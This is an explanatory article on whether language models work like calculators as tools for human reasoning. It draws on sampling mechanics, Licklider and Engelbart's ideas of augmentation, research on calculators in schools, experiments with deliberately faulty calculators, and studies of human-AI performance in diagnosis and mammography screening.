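# Language models as tools for human reasoning, and the comparison with calculators

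## What does it mean to use a language model as a tool for thinking?

A language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer requests and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. People use them to draft letters, explain contracts, write software or look for holes in a plan. Many call the program a tool and often compare it with a pocket calculator. This tool framing treats an AI system as an instrument whose purposes come wholly from the person using it. That person, the operator, sets the task, judges the result and decides what to do with it. How well the framing fits depends partly on what the program does when someone types a question.

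### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token on the list. The surrounding software then samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) write the probability of a whole answer as the product of these token probabilities. A long answer therefore results from hundreds or thousands of draws, each dependent on the ones before it.

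The probabilities come from training. Developers gather text from web crawls, books and articles and have the model predict each next token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) defines the formal objective as adjusting the model's internal numbers to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that came next. A model scores −0.51 on a token if it gave that token a probability of 0.6, and −2.30 if it gave it 0.1. Grammar, facts and common patterns of argument all help with prediction, so a model that scores well over a huge amount of text has learned a good deal of each.

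A program that only continues text is awkward to use, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore train it further. The appendix to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual method for qualities that people have to judge. People rank a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those rankings, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) contrasts this with training on problems that have verifiable solutions, such as those in mathematics, where an automatic checker can supply the score. Both methods still need people to provide the rankings or the reference answers, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) points out.

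Researchers disagree about how much this last stage adds. Some think it mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers that it could already give. Karan and Du tested this idea on models that had not had the reward training. Their procedure regenerates parts of an answer and favours versions to which the model itself assigns a high probability. It nearly matched reward training on a set of mathematics problems and did better on some programming tasks. Their models were small by the standards of late 2026, so the result may not apply to current ones.

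Sampling is the main reason the same question gets different answers. Suppose someone has described a plan, and the model has written "On balance the plan looks". The next word could be "sound" (probability 0.6), "risky" (0.3) or "weak" (0.1). In ten tries, "risky" will turn up about three times. The words that follow will tend to fit it, so a user who gets "risky" will probably also get a paragraph of reasons for caution, which will read as smoothly as the encouragement another user gets.

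A setting called temperature, written T, controls how evenly probability is spread across the possible next words. The rule is to raise each probability to the power 1/T and then divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1. With T = 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their total, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With T = 2 the same rule flattens the original probabilities to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches 0, the chance of choosing the most probable word approaches 1.

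A temperature of 0 does not always produce the model's most probable answer. Karan and Du give a toy case in which the answer "ab" has weight 0.40, while "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each. Choosing one letter at a time, the software starts with "b", because the two answers beginning with "b" have a combined weight of 0.50, and so it misses "ab", the most probable answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the mismatch to the rescaling, which temperature sampling does at every token and a ranking of whole answers would do only once.

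In practice, a language model's answers can also vary even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of this variation to changes in how busy the server is. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The number of requests a server handles together affects the order of additions inside the model, which can change the answer each user gets. Engineers can remove this source of variation, but this makes the model slower.

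### From answering to acting

A model that only produces text can still run a web search or send an email if software acts on what it writes. The software first gives the model a text list of available actions. The model then requests one of them in a format the software recognises. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches a preset limit.

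The result is an agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. The model still predicts words in the same way, but some of those words now have effects before anyone reads them. Developers partly control how much the system does on its own. For example, they can make the software stop and ask before every payment.

Usage figures point the same way. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, compared blog posts that people produced in its chat products with blog posts from Claude Code, its agent for programming work. The requests were similar. The median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, and the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Conversations in Claude Code also left more decisions to the AI when the comparison covered only one class of model, so the product seems to matter more than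 the model inside it. (People who choose Claude Code may simply like to delegate, which would account for some of the gap.)

### Augmentation before language models

Augmentation means using a machine to help a person think or decide better, while the person still does part of the work. Automation means having a machine do the whole task for them. The distinction is much older than language models, and two texts from the early 1960s argue for augmentation.

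The psychologist Licklider (1960) kept a record of his working hours and reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. To compare six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, for example, he spent several hours putting the data into comparable form and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that his sample of one was inadequate, but he drew a clear division of labour from it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, evaluate the results and step in when something improbable happened that the program did not cover. Machines would do the routine work between decisions.

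Computers in 1960 could solve only problems that someone had already formulated. Licklider hoped for a machine that would also join in the trial and error of formulating them, "turning up flaws in the reasoning" along the way. He distinguished this partnership from systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully, where people did whatever the machine could not. People would supply the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines would eventually dominate thinking. He wrote that the partnership might last 10 years or 500 before then.

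*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a Stanford Research Institute report, defines augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. Engelbart's example is an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". The clerk draws the hillside from any angle and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to build. In the general scheme, the human sets goals, makes policy and supervises, although Engelbart expected computers to help with planning and supervision too. The purpose was still to build up the person's understanding until they could make the key decision.

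Douglas Engelbart counted even pencil and paper as aids to thinking, because they let people move symbols around outside the head. To show how much depends on this, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing was slower, larger and less precise. He suggested that a civilisation with only brick pencils would have kept different records and probably developed different ideas. Handing a mental task to something outside the head is now called cognitive offloading, and the term covers the use of shopping lists and calculators as well as language models. Offloading can either augment a person's thinking or automate part of it, depending on what the person does with the effort saved.

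Anthropic's usage studies classify conversations with Claude using the older terms "automation" and "augmentation". Its March 2026 report sorts conversations into five patterns. A conversation counts as automation if the user gives an instruction, or gives one and then asks for corrections. It counts as augmentation if the user works on a task with Claude, has their own work checked, or uses Claude to learn. Anthropic classed 52 per cent of conversations on its chat site in November 2025 as augmentation and 45 per cent as automation. These labels describe the form of the exchange, so a back-and-forth that leaves the user more confused can still count as augmentation, although Engelbart would not have called it that.

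### One decision, three ways of using the model

Suppose a baker is wondering whether to open on Sundays. She expects $600 in sales, $200 in ingredient costs, and $250 in wages and energy, which would leave a gain of $150 a week.

In the most limited use, the baker writes this argument down herself and uses the model to find its weakest premise. The model returns the objection that some of the Sunday customers may be people who now come on Saturday or Monday. If they account for a third of the Sunday sales, only $400 is new money. The extra ingredients cost about $133, wages and energy still cost $250, and the gain shrinks to about $17. The baker can redo this sum on paper, and she can test the premise by opening for a few trial Sundays and checking whether sales fall on the days around them. This is close to a system that Engelbart imagined, in which a reader could pick any statement in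 an argument and trace it back to its premises. A poor objection wastes only a few minutes, because she can check it against her own argument.

She could instead type "Should I open my bakery on Sundays?", add a few facts, and receive a page of advice. The model then does most of the reasoning, though she still makes the decision. She can read the page critically, but she has no draft of her own to compare it with, and a premise the model left out is hard to notice. Because the model samples its answers, a second request might produce the opposite recommendation. Asking twice takes little effort and helps her judge how stable the advice is, though two matching answers can share the same mistake.

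A baker could also give an agent access to her accounts, website, staff rota and supplier's order page, and tell it to work out whether Sunday opening would pay and, if so, to set it up. The agent reads the accounts, concludes that it would pay, changes the opening hours, messages two employees and orders flour. If the agent overlooked customers who would merely switch days, the mistake has already affected her employees' weekends, whereas in a chat she might have caught it before acting. She set the goal and can still judge the outcome, but only after the agent has acted, unless she asked it to wait for her approval before contacting anyone.

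The same model could be used in all three cases. They differ in how much of Licklider's human share (hypotheses, criteria, evaluation) the baker keeps, and in when she looks at the model's work. Looking takes time, and people who use models heavily may not have enough of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the hours worked by interactive AI agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. An AI company is an extreme workplace, but anyone who runs several agents at once will face the same shortage of time.

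### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a language model is "just a tool" may mean that it improves the user's thinking, that the user can check its output, or that it has no goals of its own. Each of these claims can be true without the others, but people often make them together and can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

A model can improve someone's thinking with output they cannot check. If it had backed its objection about Sunday customers with a survey the baker couldn't find, the survey would be worthless to her as evidence, but the objection might still have led her to check her own receipts. Conversely, a student can have a model solve equations, confirm every solution by substituting it back in, and learn no algebra. Engelbart's framework allows for this case because he credited the amplified intelligence to the whole system of person, language,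 equipment, methods and training. That system can perform better even if the person alone is no more capable than before.

Whether something has goals doesn't determine whether it improves a person's thinking or whether that person can check its claims. A broken thermometer has no goals but still misleads people, and a language model without goals could still give the baker bad advice that she can't test. An opposing lawyer wants her adversary to lose, yet her objections can sharpen the adversary's case, and anyone can look up the rulings she cites. Whether language models have goals is a disputed question about how they behave and what training does to them, and the baker couldn't settle it by finding that the advice about Sundays was good.

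## How far is a language model like a calculator?

All three things implied by the word "tool" are true of a pocket calculator. It saves people work, they can redo its sums by hand, and nobody thinks it wants anything. But people who compare a language model with a calculator usually have only one of these similarities in mind, and which one varies from person to person.

### What people meant by the comparison

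People were already comparing language models to calculators within about two months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, mostly in arguments about schools. New York's public schools had just restricted access to ChatGPT when an interviewer asked Sam Altman, the head of its maker, OpenAI, what he would tell worried teachers. In StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), he answered that people had adapted to calculators and "changed what we tested for in math classes". He called generated text a more extreme case, with more extreme benefits.

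About a week later, *Why I Don't Buy the 'ChatGPT = Calculator for Writing' Analogy* (Romero, 2023) argued against the comparison. Romero quoted the Stanford professor Erik Brynjolfsson, who expected ChatGPT to be "the calculator for writing", and a high school teacher, Kelly Gibson, who only hoped that chatbots would become one and did not yet know how to make that happen. Romero objected that people who make the comparison pick out what makes ChatGPT look useful and leave out the rest. He also noted that the comparison implies a prediction that schools will come to accept ChatGPT because they came to accept calculators, and that what feels like cheating now will turn out not to be.

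Altman kept returning to the comparison. The Japan Times (2023) reported that in June 2023 he told students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was sort of "like a calculator for words", and that schools would have to change how they teach and evaluate students. Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024) reports that in May 2024 he joked about the old fear that if nobody had to work out a sine by hand, "then mathematical education is over".

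In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) used the phrase for a different purpose, to advise users. He thought one of their most common mistakes was to treat a model as a search engine. A model is too small to hold every fact in its training text, yet it will answer any question in fluent prose. Willison advised users to paste the facts into the request and have the model work on them, for example by summarising an essay, answering a question from supplied paragraphs or making a letter punchier. He warned that some risk remained even then, as he had seen Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard add made-up details to passages that should have come entirely from their search results.

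Altman made a historical claim that depends on what happened to pupils when calculators arrived. The record of calculators in schools is almost irrelevant to Willison's claim, which was about which jobs suit a language model.

### What calculators did to learning

Researchers have studied calculators in classrooms since the late 1960s. Barton describes the main reviews in *What Does the Research Say about Achievement of Students*. The earliest, by Marilyn Suydam, covered 75 studies and 95 comparisons between pupils who used calculators and those who did not. The calculator group scored higher in 43 comparisons and lower in 5, and the other 47 showed no significant difference.

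In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 79 studies of calculator use by pupils. About half the studies had found no significant difference between pupils who used calculators and those who did not, but the pooled results favoured calculators in most grades, even though many of the studies did not allow them in the exam. Pupils of average ability who had used calculators did better at both computation and problem solving in every grade but the fourth. Fourth-graders who had used them were better at problem solving but slightly worse at computation, perhaps because many children of nine or ten are still learning to multiply and divide on paper.

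Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies of calculator use in teaching in 2003. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews her meta-analysis with Hembree and Dessart's and two others. It describes the average effects as small to moderate and largely positive, with no evidence of a general loss of skill. By convention, a small effect is 0.2 standard deviations and a moderate one is 0.5, so a pupil in the middle of the calculator group would outscore about 58 or 69 per cent of the other group, respectively.

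The results depended heavily on how teachers used calculators. Gains were substantially larger where the curriculum made deliberate use of them than where pupils used them for drills or for checking answers. Pupils who practised with calculators but took the test without them gained little, though they lost nothing. Pupils who had calculators for both improved in computation, concepts and problem solving. That last result needs some care, because a computation test taken with a calculator partly measures the calculator. It shows what the pupil and the device can do together, which is what Engelbart wanted to improve, but many parents would want to know what the pupil can do alone.

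Barton's own review covers 52 later studies, most of them dissertations, on graphing calculators and algebra software. Of the 46 that reported overall achievement, 29 favoured the technology and one favoured teaching without it. On pencil-and-paper procedures, nine results favoured the technology, nine favoured teaching without it, and 33 showed no significant difference. Some researchers had tried to isolate the device's effect by keeping the curriculum, textbook, homework, exams and teacher the same for both groups, and most of them found no significant difference in overall achievement. Much of the benefit in the other studies therefore probably came from new lessons introduced along with the technology.

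There were less comfortable findings. A 1997 meta-analysis of college courses, by King, found that students who learned with computers or graphing calculators and then had to do without them in the test did somewhat worse on procedures, although the difference could have been chance. Lott, president of the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics from 2002 to 2004, wrote that national test data from 2000 on calculator use by fourth-graders needed careful examination in light of the many favourable studies. And LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, cite newer work in which heavier calculator use went along with weaker mathematical skill. (Pupils who struggle may simply reach for a calculator more often.)

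Altman's account of the history is still roughly right. Calculators did not end mathematical education, and things went well partly because of the changes to testing that he mentioned. But the precedent is reassuring about language models only if pupils who use them still do a similar share of the thinking themselves.

### How closely people check a calculator

Treating a language model as a tool leaves the user to judge the result. This should be easy with a calculator, since the user typed in the calculation and could often do it without help. To test whether people do check its answers, LaCour and colleagues programmed an on-screen calculator to display wrong ones, which they called "lies".

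For their first study, they recruited 240 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette and told them they were trying out a tutoring program. Half had a normal calculator, and the other half had one that added 15 per cent to the answers to the third and fifth of six problems. The third problem was 1994 minus 1942, which some students saw as bare numbers and others as a question about a grandmother's age. The answer is 52, but the altered calculator displayed 60. In the fifth problem, students divided 6,766 by 12, in some cases to find the price of a credit hour at their university.

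The researchers counted a student as suspicious on a problem if the student re-entered the calculation, or ignored the display and entered the right answer. Only 20 of the 94 students who used the calculator for the subtraction did either, and only 8 of the 109 who used it for the division. When the program invited feedback at the end, 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator said they had been suspicious of it. Students could have spotted the subtraction error without redoing the problem, because a number ending in 4 minus a number ending in 2 has to end in 2.

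Half of the students had to wait four seconds for each answer. LaCour and colleagues hoped the delay would prompt them to make their own rough estimate, but it made no detectable difference. Students who did better on a separate numeracy test were more likely to become suspicious, but they used the calculator just as much as everyone else.

An error of 15 per cent may be too small to notice, so the second study, with 120 students at Texas Tech University, raised it to 120 per cent, which made the grandmother's age 114. The researchers also added two answers that broke basic rules of arithmetic: a negative product of two negative numbers, and a product of two fractions that was larger than 1. The third study repeated the second with 122 new students and added an incentive, a $5 gift card for twelve of the top 15 per cent of performers.

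| Problem | Correct answer | Study 1: display, suspicious users | Study 2: display, suspicious users | Study 3: display, suspicious users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60, 20 of 94 | 114, 53 of 87 | 114, 53 of 96 |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648, 8 of 109 | about 1,240, 16 of 110 | about 1,240, 28 of 94 |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | not included | −63, 42 of 72 | −63, 29 of 75 |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | not included | 3.45, 26 of 99 | 3.45, 36 of 94 |

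About two in five users accepted 114 years as the gap between two dates that were 52 years apart. Students caught rule-breaking answers no more reliably than answers that were only inflated. The wording of the question had made no difference in the first study, but now it mattered a good deal. Students who read about a grandmother or a tuition bill became suspicious more often than students who saw only numbers, presumably because they could compare the display with what they knew about grandmothers and tuition.

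The gift card did not make students significantly more suspicious. Students in the third study scored higher on the numeracy questions than the earlier groups, and LaCour and colleagues infer that the incentive made them try harder without making them more watchful. The comparison is loose because two-thirds of the earlier students attended a different university. A small chance of winning $5 also gives students little reason to distrust a machine. Even students who had noticed an error by the calculator kept using it for the later problems about as often as everyone else.

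These students' habits were reasonable for the calculators they had used all their lives. A working calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so checking every answer would waste a lot of time. Bringing the same habits to a language model is riskier because language models make mistakes of their own more often.

Real calculators are also less straightforward than the one in the comparison. Thimbleby (2000), in *Calculators are needlessly bad*, reviewed a representative model of the time and found its design confusing, its documentation inadequate and its implementation bad. The order of operations can also differ between machines. Typing 2 + 3 × 4 gives 20 on many simple calculators and 14 on most scientific ones, so a user who doesn't know which kind they have can get a wrong answer even when the calculator is working as designed.

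### Which part of the work the machine takes over

Voinea and colleagues divide work with a calculator or a language model into three stages. A person supplies an input, such as numbers or a question, the tool transforms it, and the person interprets and checks the output. They argue that students learn only if they keep some responsibility for at least one of these stages.

A calculator takes over only the middle stage. When friends split a restaurant bill, the calculator adds and divides, but the friends have to decide which items to include, whether to divide at all, and whether the result makes sense. They can get these decisions wrong even if the calculator works perfectly. For example, LaCour and colleagues asked students to simplify −5.25² with a calculator that worked properly for this problem. The minus sign applies after the squaring, so the answer is −27.5625. In the second study,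 7 of 120 students got it right. Most of the others squared 5.25 correctly but gave a positive answer because they believed the two minus signs would cancel.

A language model can work at all three stages. It can suggest what the question should be, carry out the reasoning, and write up a conclusion that includes an interpretation and justification. Students could always get help with the first and last stages from a friend, as Voinea and colleagues acknowledge, but now a single program can help with all three.

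Their argument relies on the idea of an affordance, which is something a tool makes possible and, by making it easy, tends to encourage. Their example is a spellchecker, which lets people correct their spelling but, after long use, may also lead them to pay less attention to spelling as they write, because they expect the program to catch mistakes later. Similarly, a program that can produce a whole essay encourages people to leave the whole essay to it. The finished look of the text adds to the temptation, because a page of confident prose seems to need less interpretation than a bare number. The output is also harder to check than a calculator's, since a clear and sensible request to a language model can still produce a misleading answer, while correct inputs to a calculator lead to a correct result.

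This is an argument about what the technology encourages, and Voinea and colleagues collected no data of their own to test it. It also leaves out that taking part in the first stage is one of the most useful things a language model does. With a calculator, the baker would have got the same gain of $150 every time, and nothing would have prompted her to consider customers who merely switch days.

A user can still keep a model to the middle stage by following Willison's advice. The user supplies the text, asks for a specific operation on it, and checks the result against the original. This works well when the operation is nearly mechanical, such as putting a list of addresses into a standard format. Summaries are harder because the model has to select what counts as important unless the user specifies it. A tenant with a dog and a tenant who runs a business from the kitchen, for example, need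 different lists of the five most important points in a 20-page lease. That sort of judgement falls outside the middle stage in work with numbers, but it is often part of the operation in work with language, so even a careful user leaves some of it to the model.

Voinea and colleagues recommend redesigning assignments, much the same remedy that worked for calculators. For an essay, students would keep a short log explaining why they chose their angle and how the model influenced them. They would write the key sections in their own words, check at least one of the model's claims, and record how they checked it. Developers could help by adding modes that give hints instead of full answers. The aim is to develop patience, reflection, vigilance and humility. It is not yet known whether a term of such assignments would do so, and schools with few teachers and little time would find them hardest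 to run. In the calculator studies, too, differences between groups of students mostly matched differences in the quality of teaching.

### Which differences remain

Other critics have compared language models and calculators feature by feature. Engineers can largely remove the differences in repeatability and arithmetic. The remaining differences, which come from the open-ended nature of language and the way companies supply language models, are much harder to remove.

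Willison credits Andy Baio with the objection that a language model, unlike a calculator, can give different answers to the same input, because its software draws words at random. Willison called this "a very good point". Developers can make a model's answers repeatable, but this makes the model somewhat slower.

Repeatability matters less than it seems to. The faulty calculator in LaCour's experiments gave the same wrong answer each time, so students who keyed in the subtraction a second time got 60 again. Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs. A model with no randomness could still answer yes to "Should I open on Sundays?" and no to "Is Sunday opening a good idea?" A person relying on the advice would care much more about that inconsistency than about whether typing the same question twice brings the same reply.

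A calculator converts numbers to binary and applies fixed methods for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, as Boykis explains. A language model that works only by predicting text has no such methods, and early ones often got sums wrong. Haldar describes a better solution for arithmetic, in which the model interprets the language and passes the computation to a programming language. The model reads a word problem and writes a few lines of code, which an ordinary program runs. Many chatbots now work this way. The arithmetic is then as dependable as a calculator's, and any mistake is likely to be in the code that the model wrote. If the code multiplies where it should divide, the answer will be wrong even though the program multiplies correctly. Much the same happens when a student who has misunderstood −5.25² uses a calculator.

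The linguist Eldin Milak of Curtin University defends the comparison even for tasks that involve no sums, in Public Accountant's *Actually, AI is a 'word calculator'* (2025). English speakers say "salt and pepper" and "strong tea", and find "pepper and salt" or "powerful tea" odd, because they have met the first versions much more often. Linguists call such habitual combinations collocations. Milak argues that people constantly make statistical judgements of this kind without noticing, and that a language model calculates them explicitly. On this view, the phrase "word calculator" is a useful corrective to companies that describe their products as "thinking" or "dreaming".

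Milak is right about the mechanism, at least for the first stage of training, before developers start to reward some answers over others. But the collocation example is unusually favourable. "Strong tea" is correct because it is what people say, so a system that has learned what people say has also learned the right answer. Most questions people ask a chatbot are different. Whether a lease lets the landlord keep the deposit depends on the lease and the law, not on how often people have written that it does. Weather forecasts are calculated too, and people judge them by comparing them with the weather, so knowing that a model calculates its answer tells the tenant very little about whether to believe it.

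Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, takes the opposite side from Milak, although the two linguists agree about most of the facts. Rodriguez Louro's first example is 888 ÷ 8, which has one correct answer, 111. A language model replies in the same style whether a question has one correct answer, has several defensible ones, or is one on which people will always disagree. Running code helps with some questions of the first kind, but not with whether a eulogy is too long or a business plan too cautious. Such questions have no single correct answer for the user to check the reply against, so language models still differ from calculators in this respect.

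Calculators and chatbots also differ in scope. Anthony Bucci, whose reply Willison added to his post in December 2023, pointed out that a calculator has defined uses and controls, and that what happens when somebody presses those controls is well understood. Chatbots, Bucci wrote, "have an open-ended set of unspecified use cases". A calculator's keys show its owner what it can do, whereas a chatbot's text box accepts any request. In Rodriguez Louro's example, one sitting could include editing a novel, writing code for an app and producing a psychological profile of someone the user thinks they like. The user may have good reason to trust the code and none to trust the profile, but the text box looks the same for both tasks.

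A company can narrow this gap by building a product for one job. Users can learn the limits of a program that only extracts dates from contracts, and a model inside it is much closer to Willison's calculator. Bucci's objection applies to general chatbots, which most people have in mind when they make the comparison.

Rodriguez Louro also points out that calculators do not persuade. People can accept a wrong answer without being persuaded, though, as LaCour's students did when they accepted that a grandmother was 114 years old. The difference matters more once someone is suspicious. A student who doubted the calculator could settle the matter by redoing the sum on paper. A person who questions a model's answer may get three paragraphs defending it, some of them true, and then has more to check than before. The explanation can also help, because a reader may spot a false premise in it, while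 a bare number has no premises to examine. Either way, the user has to evaluate an argument, which takes different skills from redoing a subtraction.

Social bias has no real counterpart in arithmetic. Rodriguez Louro writes that tools such as ChatGPT handle mainstream English but routinely reword, mislabel or erase other varieties. An office manager in Delhi who asks a model to tidy up an email might find that it has changed "prepone the meeting", which is ordinary Indian English, to "bring the meeting forward". The manager can ask it to keep Indian usage, and better training could make the request unnecessary. But every English sentence has to be in some variety of English, so some group's usage will always be the default. Dictionaries and spellcheckers have the same problem, and people readily call them tools, so bias is a better argument against calling a language model a calculator than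 against calling it a tool.

Her remaining complaints are about the companies behind the models. Developers paid workers in Kenya a dollar or two an hour to sift traumatising material, and data centres use water that people need in some very dry places. Making calculators also took factories and metals, but on a far smaller scale. These problems matter to anyone deciding whether to use a language model at all, but they have less to do with whether it works like a calculator for the person using it.

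The company's continuing control does affect that person. A pocket calculator works the same way for as long as its owner keeps it. Most people use language models on a company's servers, where the company can replace the model overnight and decide which requests it will refuse. Some developers publish models that people can run on their own machines. The developer can't change those copies later, but they still reflect the choices it made in training. Rodriguez Louro argues that the calculator comparison suits the companies, because "A neutral tool needs no accountability, no audits, no shared governance."

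A comparison can be accurate even if it serves a company's interests, and Willison was writing advice for users. Altman himself gave better evidence for Rodriguez Louro's point. In the Harvard Gazette interview where he called ChatGPT a calculator for words, he said that society still had to work out what AI systems must never do, what their defaults should be, and how far each user could change them. He thought these tools should do what their users want, within "real limits". Calculator makers make small choices of this sort, such as which order of operations to use. A chatbot company has to decide how its product will respond to a teenager asking about diets or a voter asking about a candidate, and it makes many of those decisions before the user types anything.

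## Do people reason better with a language model?

A language model might help someone find a better answer, find it faster, or get better at finding answers alone. Researchers have to measure these outcomes separately, because a gain in one can come with a loss in another. A student can hand in a good essay and remember almost nothing from it, and a programmer can feel that they are working quickly when they are not. People who debate whether AI makes us more or less intelligent often have evidence about only one of these outcomes.

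### Is the joint result better?

A person working with an AI system can do better than they would alone but worse than the system would by itself. To find out whether this is happening, experimenters have to test the person alone, the system alone, and the two together.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Pairs tended to do better than either member alone when the human was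 the better of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Most of those experiments used older systems that classify or predict. A language model can explain its answer and respond to objections, so it might make a better partner. In October 2026, the same researchers tested this in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), pooling 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 effect sizes that included a score for the AI alone, pairs again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical pair would outscore only about 36 per cent of the better solo performers.

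A person working with a model can do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right about 50 patients and both are wrong about 10. Only the model is right about another 30, and only the doctor is right about the last 10. Separately, the doctor gets 60 right and the model gets 80. A doctor who saw the model's answers and could always tell who was right would get 90. A doctor who tossed a coin whenever the two disagreed would get about 70. To do better than the model, the doctor has to pick the right answer in more than 30 of the 40 disagreements.

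The example also helps explain how two findings can both be true. In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance most when it was better at the task than they were, which is also when the 2024 analysis found that pairs did worse than the AI alone. A doctor's answers improve a lot with a model that is usually right, but the doctor also has more correct answers to overrule by mistake.

Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, and people gained more when the AI explained its answers. These associations come from very different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have caused the improvement. The analysis is also limited because fewer than one in ten of the 2026 effect sizes included a test of the AI alone, and because it covers only peer-reviewed papers, which often describe models that companies have since replaced. AI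 agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate bodies of research support the same conclusion.

### A success in breast screening

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, describe a trial in which the division of labour between radiologists and AI worked well. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI. In the other group, a program marked suspicious areas and sent the riskier scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. The program, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), analyses images and is not a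 language model. It is still a good example of AI used as a tool, because its job was narrow and a radiologist judged every scan.

Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. The remaining cancers were found between screenings or within two years of the last one. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so screening with AI caught more cancers without calling back more healthy women. Radiologists also had fewer scans to read with AI.

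The benefit to patients is less certain. Screening missed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the detection percentages, these rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the improvement in the percentage therefore came from finding more cancers rather than missing fewer, and some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms. The trial shows that Transpara improved the radiologists' results, but no group used Transpara alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists contributed.

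### What does the operator add?

A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 tested an AI system that made diagnoses without a doctor. Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), introduced the system, MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the possible diagnoses and settle on one. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives the fullest figures. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time. General physicians were right 22 per cent of the time without reference materials and 36 per cent with textbooks and web searches. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

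Hospitals normally send cases as hard as those in the journal to specialists or teams, and the study did not test either. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese report, says the gains came largely from better underlying models and that Microsoft's panel arrangement added to them. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

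Even with those limits, the result is hard to reconcile with the view of the doctor as the operator and the model as the instrument. The system formed the hypotheses, chose the tests and evaluated the results, which is most of the work that Licklider reserved for people. The figures above don't include a doctor working with MAI-DxO, but a doctor would find it hard to improve on the system's score by choosing between its answers and their own. If the physician is right and the system wrong in 5 of every 100 cases, their scores of 36 and 83 mean that the system is right and the physician wrong in 52. To improve on the system, the physician would have to choose the correct answer in more than 52 of those 57 disagreements.

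Specialists would probably do better, and human knowledge can also help without one person having to overrule the model. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined the diagnoses of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because doctors and models tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Nobody had to spot the model's errors. Combining diagnoses will help less as models improve, because there will be fewer errors to cancel.

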